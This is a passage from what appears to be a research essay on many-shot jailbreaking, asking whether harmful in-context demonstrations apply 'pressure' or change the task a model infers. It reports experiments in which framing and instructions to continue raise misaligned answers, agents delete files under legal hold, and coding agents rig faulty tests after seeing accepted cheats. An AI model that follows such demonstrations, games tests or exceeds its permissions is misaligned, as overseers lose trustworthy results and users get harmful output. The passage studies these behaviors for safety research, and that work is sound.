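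Distance therefore explained little of the drift. In another test, the experimenters replaced the agents' past responses with meaningless sentences, and the agents drifted more when there were more of these sentences. The agents may therefore have been copying a pattern, but the report calls the evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

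The same control works for harmful demonstrations. Filler that brings every prompt to the same total length also keeps the system message at the same distance from the question. The filler's position can still matter, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding after a task description hurt performance more than padding before it. If all the filler comes last, it also moves the demonstrations away from the question. The experimenter can spread the filler between the demonstrations or test more than one arrangement. Repeating the instructions just before the question would also remove the difference in distance, but the reminder would change what the experiment measures.

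### Repeated format and wider topics

Every demonstration repeats the same question-and-answer layout. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the usual ones over several demonstrations. Part of the early rise in such an experiment could therefore come from the model learning which speaker each label marks. In tests by Kim and colleagues, question-and-answer pairs with no meaningful content also raised the harmful-response rate of some models, though these tests again included an instruction meant to weaken safeguards.

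To control for format, the experimenter can replace some harmful demonstrations with harmless exchanges in the same layout. These exchanges also show an assistant behaving properly, so they are not entirely neutral. Comparing the exchanges with plain prose of the same length helps separate the effects of layout and length.

Repeating one demonstration is another check, because it adds length and repeats the format without adding new information. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 70B, repetition alone did not steadily raise the harmful-response rate. They report an average rate of 32% with one harmful demonstration, 1% with 256 copies of it, and 79% with 512 copies, close to the context window's limit.

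A longer prompt can produce the start of a dose-response curve on harmless problems. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), the model first saw an ideal demonstration, a paraphrase of the problem it had to solve. The experimenters then padded the prompt with copies of that demonstration or with unrelated examples. Both kinds of padding improved performance at first, but as the prompt grew, performance eventually fell below the level with no demonstration.

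Random draws also cover more topics as the number of demonstrations rises. If a pool has eight equally common topics, n demonstrations cover 8(1 − (7/8)ⁿ) of them on average, which is 1 topic with one demonstration, 5.3 with 8 and 7.9 with 32. A model that responded only to the number of topics would produce a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, much like a dose effect with diminishing returns.

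Anil and colleagues found that the range of topics in the demonstrations can matter a great deal. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not lead the model to answer deceptive requests, while demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones about deception. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics, which they suggest may be due to their use of public datasets. Using the same topics in the same proportions at every count controls for this. For example, sets of 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations can each be split evenly among four topics.

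### One influential example

A larger set is also more likely to include a single demonstration that causes most of the effect. Suppose that any prompt containing at least one of a particular 2% of the demonstrations in a pool produces the harmful behavior, while the rest have no effect. The chance that a random set of n includes at least one from that 2% is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one demonstration, 15% for 8, 48% for 32 and 92% for 128. Averaged over many sets, the behavior would seem to increase smoothly with the number of demonstrations, although each set either produces it every time or has no effect.

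Real demonstrations are unlikely to divide so neatly, but they do differ. With a single demonstration, Llama 3.1 70B's rate was 61%, 47% and 25% in the three sets that Kim and colleagues compared. The standard deviation across five runs was at most 3 points in each set. Kim and colleagues reshuffled the order between runs, but the small spread suggests that all the single-demonstration runs in a set used the same demonstration. In the experiment with copies, they seem to have used a different demonstration in each run, and the standard deviation with one demonstration was 31 points.

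Averages over many sets cannot rule out that one or two demonstrations are responsible for the shift, so the experimenter should plot the rate for each set separately. If a few sets produce very high rates and the rest have little effect, this may be the explanation. Replacing a suspected demonstration with another and running the prompt again would test it directly.

### Crossing count with length

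One experiment can separate count from length if it varies both. Suppose each demonstration has about 100 tokens. The experimenter uses 0, 16 or 64 of them and adds neutral prose until the whole prompt reaches either 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, which gives six conditions. The harmful-response rates below are invented to show what three simple explanations would predict:

| Demonstrations | Total tokens | If only length matters | If only count matters | If only the demonstrations' share matters |
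|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 8,000 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 8,000 | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 32,000 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 32,000 | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 64 | 32,000 | 20% | 40% | 15% |

The main effect of length is the difference between long and short prompts, averaged over the three counts. If only length matters, this effect is 15 points, and going from 0 to 64 demonstrations changes nothing. If only count matters, the effect of length is zero, and going from 0 to 64 demonstrations adds 35 points at either length.

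In the last column, the model responds to the share of the prompt that consists of demonstrations. Going from 0 to 64 demonstrations then adds 35 points in short prompts but only 10 in long ones. Because of this interaction, the average of 22.5 describes neither case. When the length of a demonstration is fixed, the number of demonstrations and the total prompt length determine the share, so the three cannot vary independently. The experimenter can still compare 16 demonstrations in 8,000 tokens with 64 in 32,000, since they fill 20% of the prompt in both cases. If the rates were equal in these two prompts but differed between prompts with different shares, that would suggest the model responds to the share.

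### New sets and repeated samples

In the main arm of the experiment, the experimenter independently draws ten new sets of demonstrations for each combination of count and length. When there are no demonstrations, the experimenter uses ten different passages of filler instead. Asking fifty final questions per prompt gives 3,000 answers in all.

A second arm uses nested sets. The experimenter draws ten sets of 64 demonstrations and takes 16 from each to form the smaller sets. Because each set of 64 contains its matching set of 16, differences between sets largely cancel out when the two counts are compared. If the experimenter also tests counts in between, a sudden rise in one set's curve would show where an influential demonstration may have entered.

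With nested sets, an odd demonstration in a small set also affects the larger set built from it, so the errors at different counts are correlated. Independent sets avoid this problem but give noisier comparisons between counts. In both arms, the order of demonstrations should be random, because otherwise the added ones might always be closest to the question.

Many experiments use far fewer sets. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), researchers who use many demonstrations tend to draw one random set and reuse it for every question. They can then collect more answers, but these do not show how another set would have performed.

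If the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation σ, and the experimenter collects m answers from each of S sets, the variance of the average is about

σ²/S + v/(S m)

where v is the variance of a single answer within a set. More answers per set reduce only the second term. Suppose the average rate is 30% and σ is 10 percentage points. With 200 answers from one set, the standard error is about 10.5 points, and with 20,000 answers it is still 10. With 20 answers from each of ten sets, also 200 in total, it is about 4.5 points. (The formula leaves out variation between final questions, which matters if the experimenter wants to generalize to new ones.)

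*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, comes closer to the ideal. The experimenters drew ten sets of examples for each nonzero count, used the same sets for all questions and reported the standard deviation across sets. They also balanced the answer labels where possible. They took only one answer per question and set, so, as they point out, the standard deviation includes some randomness from sampling the answers.

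A report of such an experiment should give the average number of tokens in each condition, with demonstrations and filler counted separately, and name the tokenizer used. It should state the order of the demonstrations and whether that order changed between runs. It should show the results for each set of demonstrations, or at least the spread between sets, separately from the spread between repeated answers.

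The condition with zero examples needs to be reported in the same detail. A graph that started at one example would leave out the 97% rate that Kim and colleagues measured with no demonstrations. A rate of zero also needs its sample size, because no harmful answers in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

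## More pressure or a different inferred task

Suppose an experimenter matches prompt lengths, balances topics, draws many sets of demonstrations, and still finds that harmful answers become more common as the count rises. It is tempting to read the curve as a measure of how much pressure the model can resist. That reading needs three premises:

- Only the number of demonstrations changes between conditions.
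- Each demonstration pushes the model toward the same behavior.
- The model's view of its task stays constant.

Careful design can secure the first premise and go some way toward securing the second. The third depends on the model, so careful prompt design can't guarantee it. In the shop that requires receipts, a new clerk who sees one form without a receipt in the folder may think it's a mistake. A clerk who sees twenty may think the shop's policy is to accept such forms, so adding more of them can change the clerk's idea of the job.

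Pressure and the inferred task correspond to different parts of one equation. If t ranges over the tasks the model might take itself to have, then

P(harmful answer) = Σₜ P(t | context) × P(harmful answer | t, context)

Demonstrations that change the inferred task change the first factor, while pressure changes the second. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 40%. The model may still assign nearly all its probability to the role of an ordinary assistant, but give harmful answers 40% of the time in that role. Or it may assign equal probability to the ordinary role and to one in which it would give harmful answers 80% of the time. The measured rate would be about the same in both cases.

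### Bayesian accounts leave out pressure

In the Bayesian accounts of Arora, Zhang, Bigelow and their colleagues, each task, mode or persona has a fixed chance of producing the behavior, so demonstrations can change only the model's belief about which one applies. Bigelow and colleagues go furthest by setting the probability of an answer that matches a persona equal to the model's belief in that persona. Their theory cannot account for a model that misbehaves without changing its belief about its role.

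The good fit of such formulas is not evidence against the pressure explanation. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the constant b in their formula as the model's prior belief, and the term that grows with the number of examples as evidence. The formula would make the same predictions if we interpreted b as the model's resistance and the growing term as the pressure on it.

Activation steering comes closer to a push that is separate from evidence, because within limits it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. But Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, so that the model assigns the persona a higher probability before it sees any examples. Distinguishing a change in belief from a push on behavior would require a measure of belief other than the behavior itself.

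### Recognizing a task and learning one

Earlier research on harmless tasks suggests how the number of examples might matter if a model infers a task from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models labeled examples of tasks such as sentiment analysis, usually 16 at a time. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance generally fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and usually stayed well above performance with no examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance more, typically by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kinds of text and labels to expect.

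Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divided in-context learning into two abilities. In task recognition, a model works out which familiar task the examples come from and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and answers. Pure recognition does not depend on which answer belongs to which input:

P(y | x*, all pairs) = P(y | x*, all inputs, all answers)

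Random labels isolate recognition because they keep the inputs and the possible answers but break the pairing between them. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues kept the correct pairings but replaced the meaningful labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for every prompt, so the model could not get the answer from what it had learned in training.

Recognition should level off early, since a few examples are enough to identify a familiar task, while learning should keep improving as examples are added. Results on 16 datasets matched this prediction. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of examples grew. Min and colleagues had likewise found little gain beyond eight examples. Large models kept improving when the labels were arbitrary, and with 32 examples the largest did better than with random labels.

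The same experiments narrowed the scope of the earlier finding about random labels. Random labels hurt performance more as model size and the number of examples increased, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 examples.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found a similar contrast in one small model, LLaMA-7B. When the task was to name a country's capital, one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and more examples added little. The other task was to sort strings into two groups by an unstated rule (whether they had at least six characters). Accuracy rose gradually from the 50% expected by guessing and passed 80% only with more than seven examples.

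They also copied internal activations from a prompt with good examples into one without them. For the capitals task, copying the activations at the final position restored most of the performance. For the sorting task, doing the same left the model near chance. The researchers had to copy activations from the answer in every example, which suggests that each example contributed part of the rule.

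Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two abilities to largely different attention heads. One group moves the model's internal state toward the set of possible labels, and the other moves it toward the correct label within that set. The experiments used eight examples throughout, so they do not show how each group's contribution changes with the number of examples.

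By this standard, the rise that Anil and colleagues found up to 205 demonstrations looks like learning. But the model can already write an insult or say yes to a question, so it has little to learn. Recognition can also be slow if the task starts out very improbable. If each demonstration doubles the odds of a task, one that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 97% after five demonstrations, while one that starts at a million to one against needs 20 to reach even odds. Safety training may make harmful roles very improbable at the start.

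Bigelow and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. For traits that models accept more readily, such as an interest in science or music, the behavior sometimes rose more sharply or leveled off earlier. Their formula also worked for a sentiment task with switched labels, where the model had to learn a new mapping. A late rise therefore can't show whether a model is learning a task or slowly recognizing one. Pan and colleagues add that learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches new examples to patterns from its training.

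### Narrow topics and unfamiliar labels

In the topic test by Anil and colleagues, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests, but varied demonstrations from every category except deception did. In an appendix that extends the test to the other categories, leaving out the category of the final question usually weakened the effect somewhat, but the harmful-response rate still rose with the number of demonstrations.

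If demonstrations wore down a general reluctance to give harmful answers, those about discrimination should have had some effect on deceptive requests. Their failure to do so makes more sense if the model infers a task from the demonstrations. Suppose harmful requests fall into four equally common categories, one of which is discrimination. Eight randomly chosen demonstrations would all concern discrimination about once in 65,000 cases if the task were to answer any harmful request, but every time if the task were to answer only discriminatory ones. Adding more demonstrations about discrimination favors the narrow task even more strongly.

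The same reasoning does not easily explain the result with the varied set. Demonstrations from three of the four categories fit a task of answering everything except deceptive requests better than a task of answering everything. Each demonstration favors the narrower task by a factor of 4/3, so 128 of them favor it by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Claude 2.0 nevertheless answered the deceptive requests. Either its prior probability for the narrower task was tiny, or it did not treat the demonstrations as a random sample from the task.

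A pressure account can also pass the test if pressure spreads more to similar requests. Some requests about crime or violence may resemble deceptive requests more closely than discriminatory requests do. The test rules out a single pressure that acts equally on all harmful requests.

In an experiment with unfamiliar speaker labels, Anil and colleagues measured how the model's internal representation of the speakers changed. They compared the activations at each new label with the direction that normally separates user from assistant, which they had calculated from 1,000 ordinary conversations. Over the first few exchanges, the activations came to line up with the correct speaker. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant message, which at first caused the model to represent the speakers the wrong way round.

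Here, adding exchanges changed how the model read the context, contrary to the third premise. It changed the model's reading of who was speaking, not of whether to behave badly. With the usual labels, the alignment hardly changed over the conversation. The model learned the new labels within a few exchanges, so learning them cannot explain a rise in harmful answers between 64 and 205 demonstrations.

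### The same harmful answers in two framings

Liu and colleagues' comparison of demonstrations with documents tests the third premise more directly because it holds the count fixed. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average gap was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Each average covers ten separate sets of eight harmful answers, with 64 final questions per set. The gap was positive in all twenty sets, ranging from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. If framing made no difference, all ten sets on a topic would agree in direction only about once in 500 experiments.

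The effect extended to questions unrelated to the harmful advice. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 questions that didn't involve money, danger, health or crime, the gaps were still 27 and 30 points. On 35 new questions chosen to bring out bad traits, the gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points across four text layouts.

Because the documents left out the user questions, the demonstrations supplied extra text as well as a different framing. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues took one set of eight answers about finance and presented it in eight ways, collecting 128 answers for each:

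| Presentation of the eight harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents without the introductory header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
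| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The two labeled versions kept the questions and still had almost no effect, so the extra text cannot explain the gap. The plain log showed an assistant misbehaving eight times but rarely led Gemini to do the same. Adding an instruction to continue raised the rate by 48 points for the log and by 68 points for the documents.

These rates come from a single set of answers, so the differences between neighboring rows may not hold for other sets. The rates for prompts with an instruction to continue are probably too low. In a small check that deliberately included difficult cases, a human rater judged all 11 of Gemini's sampled answers to such prompts misaligned, while the judge model labeled only two of them misaligned.

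### Content and instructions

An instruction to continue in the same way might lower the quality of answers whatever text it refers to. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote sound advice on the same topics, keeping each piece within two words of the length of a harmful one. With the instruction, the sound advice produced no misaligned answers, while the harmful advice produced 54.3% for both finance and sports. Without the instruction, the harmful advice produced at most 1.4%. In this experiment, misaligned answers were common only when the prompt combined harmful advice with the instruction.

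Another condition replaced the examples with a description of a character with bad values. Misaligned answers reached 68.8% with the description written for finance, compared with 41.4% for eight examples in the same experiment. For sports, the rates were 42.2% and 23.4%. Gemini evidently did not need examples to learn how to give bad advice, which suggests that the examples worked largely by indicating which role to play, as task recognition would predict.

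Text that tells the model how to regard the demonstrations can also cancel their effect. Liu and colleagues used prompts that instructed the model to continue the harmful pattern, which produced misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time. When they added a system message marking the material as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to 0 out of 105 answers in each of four conditions. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with 205 demonstrations. Warnings before and after the prompt lowered the rate of harmful responses from 61% to 2%, while 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered it only to 54%.

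The messages resemble the note on the folder of refund forms, but that kind of note could also remind the clerk who already knows the rule to follow it. Liu and colleagues point out that their system message changed both the status of the text and the priority of the instructions. The comparison between warnings and refusals is also uneven, because one warning was next to the final question while the refusals were as far from it as possible.

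### Assistant answers and tool results

Liu and colleagues also varied who appeared to have produced the harmful text. In one version, it formed the assistant's earlier turns in a real multi-turn conversation. In the other, it came back from a software tool that the assistant had called. The final message either did or did not ask the model to continue in the same way. Besides Gemini, they tested xAI's Grok 4.1, with 105 answers per condition:

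| Model and topic | Assistant turns, no instruction | Assistant turns, instruction | Tool results, no instruction | Tool results, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction whether the text came from the assistant or from a tool, but Grok followed it only for the assistant's own turns. In finance, the instruction added 35 points for assistant turns and 1 for tool results. The difference is large, but the questions fell into only seven groups, and after correction for multiple tests the p-values were 0.09 for finance and 0.06 for sports.

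The columns without an instruction count against the idea that bad behavior builds up by repetition. Gemini almost always behaved well in its next answer even when its own conversation already contained eight harmful ones. On the same 35 questions, it misbehaved in more than half of its answers when the demonstrations came in a single message that ended with an open slot for the assistant's reply. An experimenter who reported only the number of demonstrations would give both prompts a dose of eight.

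### Models with no gap

Demonstrations did not affect every model. In Grok, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false factual claims. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it was 6.2 points for false claims and near zero for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either framing. These three models gave only 32 answers per condition, so the true rate for each could be as high as about 9%.

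Liu and colleagues also tested several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, some with as many as 128 demonstrations. They found no consistent advantage for demonstrations over documents. Most of these models refused or became incoherent instead of following the pattern.

These results limit how widely the framing effect applies, but they do not favor pressure over an inferred task. A model that never misbehaves may have inferred the harmful task and declined it, or it may never have inferred it. A model that misbehaved often and equally in both framings would be evidence for pressure, but no model in the study clearly did so.

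Liu and colleagues also measured a different behavior from the one in many-shot jailbreaking. They mostly asked harmless questions and looked for bad attitudes in the answers, whereas Anil and colleagues asked for prohibited help, which safety training specifically teaches a model to refuse. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked questions on the same topics as the harmful documents. When the prompt asked the model to follow the documents' behavior, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. So framing also affects advice on the documents' own topics, but a model would not normally refuse these questions either.

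### From 2 to 64 examples

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples for Gemini. The table gives misaligned answers as a share of the coherent ones:

| Examples | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | False claims, demonstrations | False claims, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 0% | 14.3% | 0% |
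| 16 | 27.4% | 0% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |

Two demonstrations about finance had as much effect as eight, and false claims reached roughly their full effect at four. Pan and colleagues associate this kind of early leveling-off with recognition. For finance, the rate of misaligned answers then fell to 7.8% at 64 demonstrations. If every demonstration added pressure toward misaligned answers and nothing else changed, the rate should not have fallen.

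The experiment used only one set of examples for each topic, and Liu and colleagues warn that the composition of the larger sets or the prompt length may have caused the decline. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had about 64 answers, too few to interpret the small rise at 48. The fall from about 40% to 8% is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but its cause is unknown.

Gemini refused more often as the prompt grew longer, possibly because two pieces of reckless advice suggest a character to play, while 64 look like an attempt to manipulate the model. The inferred task would then have changed twice. This explanation is speculative. If a rise in harmful answers is taken to show that the model has inferred a harmful task, and a fall that it has inferred something else, almost any curve would fit. Testing the idea requires a measure of the inferred task that does not depend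 on the rate of harmful answers.

### Whether an invitation to continue is pressure

A defender of the pressure reading could reply that an invitation to continue is itself pressure. People often go along with a group because the group expects it, and an explicit instruction seems to exert more pressure than an example alone. On this view, demonstrations work through pressure, and documents have little effect because they exert none.

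Liu and colleagues describe a similar earlier account by Afonin and colleagues, who explain this kind of misalignment as a conflict between safety and following the context. Demonstrations could strengthen the tendency to follow the context until it outweighs safety. But documents are context too, and Gemini could follow them by using their contents as information. The account can therefore explain the results only if it specifies what following a given context means, which depends on the task the context presents.

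The reply depends partly on how pressure is defined. If pressure includes anything that makes a behavior more likely, then an invitation to continue is pressure, but so is a job description. That definition does not distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that does what it understands its job to be. Under the narrower definition, pressure makes a behavior more likely without changing the model's understanding of the task. An instruction to continue a pattern is then not pressure, because it tells the model what its task is.

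Even under the broad definition, the number of harmful answers is a poor measure of pressure. That number was fixed at eight, but the rate ranged from 0 to 68% depending on the presentation. If that range reflects pressure, most of the pressure came from something other than the number of answers. A curve plotting the rate against the number of answers would then describe resistance under one framing, and its height and slope could differ under another.

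Liu and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism. They accept that demonstrations and documents assign different tasks to the same text, and that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern of results, because a model following its examples would give harmful or safe answers to match them. That explanation is close to an inferred task, since the model would be doing what the prompt seemed to ask.

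They also looked for an internal cause in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction in its activations that separated one condition, harmful text with an instruction to continue, from the others, and the direction carried over from finance to sports. But pushing the activations along it did not induce misaligned answers, and pushing against it had no clearer effect than pushing along unrelated directions. The direction may reflect the inferred task without controlling what the model does.

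### Results that would support the pressure reading

The strongest support for pressure would be a rise in harmful answers while an independent measure of the inferred task did not change. The experimenter could run each prompt twice, once ending with the usual question and once with a request to describe the task. If the model described the same task at 0, 8 and 64 demonstrations but misbehaved more often as the number rose, pressure would be the better explanation. The model's descriptions may not match what drives its behavior, so a measure based on its activations would be a useful check. That measure would also need a steering test like the one the direction in gpt-oss-20B failed.

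The experimenter could also vary the framing at each count. If harmful text only adds pressure, 64 demonstrations should add as much to the log-odds of bad behavior as 64 documents do, even if the two framings start from different levels. If the model infers a task, the curve should be steep when the prompt presents the text as behavior to continue and nearly flat when it presents the text as evidence. The sweep by Liu and colleagues points toward an inferred task, since the rate of bad behavior with documents stayed at or near zero throughout, but a slope in log-odds can be hard to see when rates are that low.

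For example, suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −6 for demonstrations and −9 for documents, and that 64 examples add 4 in both cases. The rate rises from 0.2% to 12% for demonstrations and from 0.01% to 0.7% for documents. With documents, the experimenter would expect less than one misaligned answer in 64 sampled answers and would probably record zero. The observed rates would then suggest that documents had no effect, even though the examples shifted the log-odds equally in both framings.

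Scoring yes/no questions by probability would avoid this problem. If the slopes in log-odds were equal across framings for many sets of examples, that would be good evidence for a pressure that does not depend on the inferred task. The evidence would be stronger if the slope also persisted when the examples were labeled as mistakes.

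## When the examples show strategic behavior

Many people worry more about a model that misleads its overseers or cheats for its own gain than about one that writes something offensive. One of the four categories of prohibited requests in the many-shot experiments is "deception", but whether the results are also evidence about strategic behavior depends on what the demonstrations show.

### Four kinds of demonstrated behavior

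A demonstration can show at least four things:

- compliance with a harmful request, such as writing a scam email for a user who asks for one
- a questionnaire answer that expresses a trait, such as agreeing with a Machiavellian statement
- a false statement, such as a wrong label on a film review
- a strategic act, such as hiding a mistake from an overseer or rigging a test in order to pass it

The deception category used by Anil and colleagues belongs to the first kind. After 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 answered 73% of those requests, giving users the deceptive material they had asked for. The model was not deceiving the users, though it might have helped them deceive someone else. The personality questions are closer to strategy in subject matter, but a model that answers "yes" to a Machiavellian statement is only describing itself. The answer doesn't show what the model would do if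 manipulation were to its advantage.

A model's false statement may be a mistake, copied from the examples, or a lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, calls a fabrication strategic when the model produces false information because doing so advances an objective. This causal condition is hard to test, since models with and without an objective can write the same false sentence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that many published test cases may not be strategic deception.

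### Copying that looks like strategy

The clearest early evidence on false examples comes from a task where a model gains nothing by lying. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 demonstrations of text classification with every label wrong. The errors were consistent within a prompt, so all sports might be labeled "animal". For the open model GPT-J, the gap in accuracy between correct and false demonstrations tended to widen as the number of demonstrations rose, and it averaged 28 percentage points at 40. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations had taught, so it wasn't merely confused.

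Halawi and colleagues also read off the model's provisional answer at each layer. Accuracy with correct and false demonstrations was similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply. Certain attention heads in the later layers attended to the false labels and copied them. Disabling all the late heads raised GPT-J's accuracy with false labels from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only about one point.

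So copying alone can make false answers more common as the number of false examples grows. "False" is also ambiguous when the labels are swapped consistently, because the swapped labels define a new task, and a model that learned it would be answering correctly by the standard of the prompt.

Copying can also produce something that looks like deliberate rule-breaking. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one version, the model first handled a file whose legal hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct. It later handled a similar file that was still under a hold. In the most affected of 13 models, that one precedent raised the violation rate from 5.5% to 53%.

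The agent seems to have misjudged which records it was allowed to delete, though the log alone could suggest that it knowingly destroyed protected ones. It gained nothing from the deletion, and when the researchers asked models for a verdict before each action, most judged the forbidden item to be allowed. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. Adding three more precedents to the first made little difference, so a plot of the effect against the number of examples would have been nearly flat after one.

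### Crossing the count with an incentive

An experimenter can separate copying from strategy by varying the number of demonstrations and, independently, whether the demonstrated act would help the agent reach its goal. Suppose an agent reports a warehouse's stock to an auditor. Its instructions are to report accurately, but it also has the goal of getting the site a larger budget. Each demonstration shows an agent overstating the stock where a high figure brings more money. The experimenter then tests the agent in three versions of the final situation, where a high figure brings a larger budget, the figure has no effect, or a low figure brings a larger budget.

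These invented rates show what two simple explanations predict:

| Final situation | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations, imitation | 16 demonstrations, goal-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high figure pays | 2% too high | 40% too high | 40% too high |
| Nothing depends on the figure | 0% | 40% too high | 0% |
| A low figure pays | 2% too low | 40% too high | 40% too low |

Using only the top row would not distinguish the explanations. The bottom row is the most informative because the strategic act there is the opposite of the demonstrated one. An imitator keeps overstating the stock, even though this now hurts the site, while a goal-sensitive model understates it.

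The middle row needs more care. Let I be 1 if the act pays and 0 if it doesn't, and let g(n) be whatever function describes the growing effect of n demonstrations. A simple model is

log-odds(act) = a + b g(n) + c I + d g(n) I

Pure imitation means b is positive while c and d are zero. A positive d means demonstrations have more effect when the incentive is present. But rates can suggest an interaction when there is none, as in the comparison of demonstrations with documents. If 16 demonstrations and the incentive each add 3 to log-odds of −6, the rate is 4.7% with either one alone but 50% with both, even though d is zero. A reversal in the direction of the lie appears in both rates and log-odds.

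Goal-sensitive behavior could still come from the examples, because a model might infer the rule "report whichever figure gives the higher payoff" and follow it as a pattern. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related problem about an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, used an insider tip and then concealed it. The experimenters supplied the role and the objective, so the result doesn't show that the model had a deceptive objective of its own. Similarly, the warehouse test can show that behavior follows a payoff, but not where the goal came from.

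### One cheat or several

The best evidence on exposure to strategic behavior concerns cheating on programming tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

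Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Those cheats came from live teammates, so they may have clustered on problems that invited cheating. Vaid dealt with this in later experiments by planting the record, and in one of them varied the number of accepted cheats from zero to three, with 78 agents per condition:

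| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the first example of cheating raised the log-odds more than four times as much as the next two together. This comparison does vary the dose, but only over a very short range, and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no room left to rise after one example.

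Luna's 44% with no cheats in view is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence describes what pays, so it resembles an incentive, and two of the experiments together come close to crossing it with exposure:

| | No cheat in view | Accepted cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 6% | 81% |
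| With the sentence | 44% | 96% |

The sentence added 38 percentage points when there was no cheat to see and 15 when there was one. In log-odds it added 2.5 and 1.8, a difference well within sampling error, so the two influences may simply add up on that scale. This is only a rough version of the test, because the record without the sentence still marked the cheat as accepted, which is also evidence that cheating works.

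Vaid considers two explanations for the spread. Acceptance may act as permission, or the cheat may supply a method that the agent had not thought of. The effect of the labels supports the permission explanation. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, even though the code was the same. But 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which suggests that they may have borrowed the method. They weren't necessarily copying blindly, since they could run the visible tests themselves and see that such code passed.

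The results on a second problem are harder to explain as copying, because a cheat written for one faulty test won't pass another. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have depended on the conversation, which often contained the agent's own first cheat as well as the teammate's, and so more than one cheat.

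Not every model followed the pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

### Cheats from other tasks

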